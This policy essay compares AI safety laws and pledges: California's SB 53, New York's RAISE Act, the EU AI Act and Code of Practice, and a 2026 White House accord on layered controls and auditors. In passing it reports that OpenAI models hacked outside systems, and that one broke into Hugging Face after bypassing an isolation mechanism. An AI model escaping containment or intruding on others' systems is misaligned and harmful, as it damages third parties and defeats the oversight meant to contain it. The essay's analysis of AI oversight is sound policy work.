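Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

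The legislature gave its reasons in the text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but some weren't reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Every large frontier developer must now write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. A large developer must also:

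- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders were involved
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger
- let employees who work on these risks report concerns anonymously.

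Only the state attorney general can sue, for fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, about the smallest that counts as large. Delaying a release could easily cost a leading developer more, so the fine alone is a weak reason to keep an expensive promise.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A developer must explain how it defines its thresholds, but it could set them so high that no model ever reached one. Because it can be fined for breaking its own promises, it has a reason to promise less, or to keep phrases such as "may consider", which SaferAI's researchers had already found in most frameworks. Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping its pause commitment, but any company revising its framework in early 2026 also had this reason to promise less.

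The law also defines an incident narrowly. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't apply when OpenAI's models hacked outside systems, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. A developer must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a cyberattack generally counts only if it is catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. By early December 2026, California's attorney general and a state senator had introduced a stricter bill with "speed limits" for AI development, according to *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (CBS News, 2026).

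### New York's RAISE Act and its imitators

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment explained at the time that the bill would bar developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. This would have required models to be safe to a certain degree, whatever their developers had promised.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, which became law in March 2026, removed the bar on releases and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", in the words of IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

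Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026 with some additional requirements. KPMG (2026) suggests that the three states could together create a "de facto" national standard. This is plausible because a company can't easily use a different safety framework in each state.

Congress could still override all three. In a March 2026 policy framework, the White House asked for a federal law to replace state AI rules, although two earlier attempts in Congress had failed (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is nevertheless emerging that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

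### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. They all must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must also test the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

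The Code of Practice explains how to do this in more detail than the Act does. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Published in July 2025, it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet the Act's duties either way. Those that sign can use the Code to show that they are complying with the Act.

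The European Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Meta has to show the Commission by other means that it meets the same duties, and xAI has to do so for its transparency and copyright duties. The Commission warned that companies that hadn't signed could expect more requests for information.

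| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Much the same companies | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to have a framework | Yes, published | Yes, published | Under the Code, but publication is limited |
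| Duty about strictness | None beyond the developer's own framework | None beyond the developer's own framework | To mitigate systemic risks and keep security adequate |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

The European duty is vague, but it lets a regulator decide that a company's safeguards aren't good enough, which California's attorney general can't do if the company has followed its own framework. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the market, a much more serious threat to a large developer than a $1 million fine.

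### Did the deadlines improve the frameworks?

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The evidence partly supports the view that the deadlines caused the improvement.

All five companies had at least a draft framework by February 2025, months before Newsom signed SB 53. The other four companies in the index, Mistral and the three Chinese developers, still had none in June 2026. The laws therefore don't seem to have led any of the nine to publish a first framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly notes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do.

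The case that regulation affected the content of developers' frameworks is stronger. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months and missed the deadline. It published the full version that August, a few weeks after signing the safety chapter of the European Code. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, one of four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess. California's SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation, so it can't have prompted the addition. The Code may not have prompted it either, since developers had taken part in its consultations and its drafters may have picked up ideas that Google was already working on.

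Frameworks were also getting longer for reasons unrelated to law. Companies had promised from the start to update them, and their models were becoming more dangerous. Meta expanded its framework without signing the Code, although the Act and SB 53 still applied to it.

During the same period, four of the five companies weakened their pledges to pause, so their frameworks became fuller but not stricter in every respect. This is what one would expect from laws that mostly require companies to describe what they do. The institute's reviewers judged that the new frameworks had "weak teeth". OpenAI's leaders could override the company's safety advisory group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release a model.

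SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. If the reviewers are right about xAI, its framework may not meet even this modest requirement, five months after the law took effect. California's attorney general would have to go to court to settle whether it does.

Mistral's case shows why it matters whether a law requires developers to publish their frameworks or only to give them to a regulator. Mistral signed the European Code but had published no framework by June 2026. The Code requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, but they have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to deal with the risks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Mistral has a framework that only the regulator has seen, or none. Mistral's revenue is probably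 too low for California's stricter duties to apply.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a pledge to the White House on 29 September 2026, formally called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI.

*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea and circulated the draft. Meta thus drafted a pledge that wasn't tied to any law after refusing to sign the European Code, which had a law behind it. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the pledge, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Both companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments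 and the European Code, so they aren't generally reluctant to make such promises.

The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
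3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the companies already had several of these practices in place. The practices hadn't always worked. An OpenAI model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet.

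*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the accord was only "a start". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the accord creates no legal requirement.

### The dates agreed in December

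The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it now owns. They agreed to the dates in this table, which come from Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
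| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Present a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum in-house standards for the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to review its compliance |

The last item is worded more weakly than the rest. In the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to having the internal standards but "will aim" to have the committee meet.

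These dates make the pledge easier to check, because by New Year's Day anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. But companies face no penalty for missing a date, and nobody is responsible for enforcing the accord. The auditors have no deadline, and the five commitments don't include publishing their findings. Each company also chooses its own auditor and writes the minimum standards for its own controls. By contrast, a common body inspected nuclear utilities, and its grades affected their insurance premiums.

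The accord could gain some legal force through SB 53. A developer's framework under that law must describe how it uses outside assessors and incorporates industry best practices. If a company wrote its promise to use an external auditor into its framework, it would have to keep the promise or publicly change the framework. It could also be fined for a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company could avoid this by leaving the accord out of its framework and saying little about it.

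### How the accord compares with the Metric Conversion Act

The accord resembles the American metric law of 1975 in some ways, since in both cases Washington endorsed a change and left it to choice:

| | Metric Conversion Act of 1975 | White House accord, with its December dates |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Act of Congress | Pledge by six companies |
| Who is expected to act | Anyone who chooses to convert | Six named signatories |
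| Stated aim | To coordinate increasing use of metric | To establish four layers of control |
| Deadline | None | Two, for the first steps |
| Penalty | None | None |
| Body in charge | Metric Board without compulsory powers | Task force that agreed the dates with the companies |
| Outside check on adopters | None | Auditor whom the company hires |

The accord sets firmer dates and responsibilities than voluntary metric conversion did. A signatory without an auditor in January 2027 will have broken a public promise, which was not true of a machine shop still using inches in 1985. It is also easier to follow up with six companies than with an entire economy.

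AI safety standards need firm requirements more than the metric system did. Many large American manufacturers wanted a target date in the 1970s so they would know when their suppliers and customers would convert. AI developers get no such benefit from a common date, because one company's safety controls don't have to work with another's. With a common date, each company can see whether its rivals have hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor is thorough. The companies can therefore meet all the deadlines and still compete by spending as little as possible on the controls.

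### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo think governments should leave most of AI governance to private consensus standards. Companies, researchers and public-interest groups negotiate these standards in a standards body, and companies then choose whether to adopt them. Mueller and Yoo consider this approach imperfect but call it the best of the "second-best" options. They want people to compare it with regulation as it works in practice, including its delays and the lobbying that shapes it.

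Their first argument is that competition between standards selects better ones than officials do. Wi-Fi became the main way of connecting devices to local networks because it was faster than Bluetooth and had a longer range, though many people had once expected Bluetooth to win. In the 1990s, by contrast, the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have let the police read messages. Few people adopted it, and a researcher found serious flaws in it.

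Mueller and Yoo also doubt that regulators can know enough. Companies have paid new AI PhDs as much as $800,000 a year, which governments can't match, and officials tend to learn about a development long after the people who made it. European lawmakers spent over a year on an AI Act that assumed each system would have a particular use, then had to overhaul it when ChatGPT appeared. Within months of Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with far less computation. Critics said the bill's threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect.

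Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that private standards have their own problems. Large companies can pay specialists to attend every meeting, while campaigners often can't afford to take part. ISO also charges 199 Swiss francs for its main standard on managing AI. Mueller and Yoo think standards bodies could reduce these problems through better design and support for poorer participants. They also think that lobbying distorts legislation too.

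Their criticism is strongest against laws that dictate technical methods. SB 53 instead lets the people with the expertise choose the method, and requires them to write it down and follow it. The European Code is closer to a negotiated standard than to an official's specification. Their criticism of thresholds is still valid, though, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047. A state department must review the definition every year, but only the legislature can change the number.

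The comparison with Wi-Fi is less convincing for safety. Buyers could tell which wireless connection was faster, and they got the benefit themselves. The people who would suffer from a badly secured AI model mostly aren't the ones choosing between safety standards. Mueller and Yoo accept that companies may judge a standard by criteria other than the public interest, but count on the threat of regulation to correct this. That threat depends on the government's willingness to carry it out, and it is less believable when the White House tells companies to police themselves and tries to override the states that regulate them. State laws may therefore help voluntary standards by showing that legislators will act.

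### Could early laws fix the wrong standard?

A law passed too soon may make everyone adopt a poor standard and keep it. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which opposes many state AI laws, gives an example from California, where the legislature voted in 2025 to require large online platforms to label AI-generated content. Governor Gavin Newsom asked legislators to fix the law before it took effect, warning of unintended consequences and threats to privacy. By then the idea had already spread to New York, Florida and Virginia.

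Supporters of SB 53 take this danger seriously. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies but waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose how they work, and the government gets the means to check their claims.

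This answers much of the objection, because requiring developers to report does less damage than requiring them to use a method that turns out not to work. Reporting rules can still entrench mistakes. If California collects the wrong information about incidents, as the episode with OpenAI's models suggests, New York and Illinois may copy the mistake. Ziosi expects California's early choices to affect how it manages AI risks for years.

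Private bodies can also standardise too early. Mueller and Yoo give the example of OSI, a set of network protocols that ISO planned in the 1980s before engineers had learned what worked. Many governments backed OSI, but it was too complicated, and simpler internet protocols that engineers had already tested replaced it. The case suggests that government support can't always keep a bad standard in use when users have a better one.

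### What about foreign rivals?

A country that regulates its own developers may give an advantage to developers elsewhere. In the earlier example of ten firms and a costly safety standard, firms outside a binding agreement did better than those inside it. A domestic law can't easily change this if the outside firms are in another country.

The EU regulates access to its market, so an American or Chinese company has to comply if it wants European customers. Companies can also stay out of that market. Frontier developers have sometimes released new models later in the EU and Britain, or not at all, according to a research summary listed alongside GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Regulation may not be the reason in every case, but a regulator has less power over companies that can do without its market.

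The strength of this objection depends on what the law requires. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents costs a large developer little, so a foreign rival gains little by avoiding these requirements. A legal duty to delay a dangerous model would cost much more, and the objection is serious for a law like that. California and New York have so far avoided the problem by not imposing such a duty.

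Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards cross borders more easily than laws, and that governments have repeatedly failed to agree on related subjects such as privacy. But they point out that AI systems depend much less on global uniformity than the internet does. A Chinese company had to adopt the internet's protocols to connect to the rest of the world, but it can sell a capable model without adopting anyone else's safety standard. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba signed the voluntary Seoul commitments, which were open to companies from any country.
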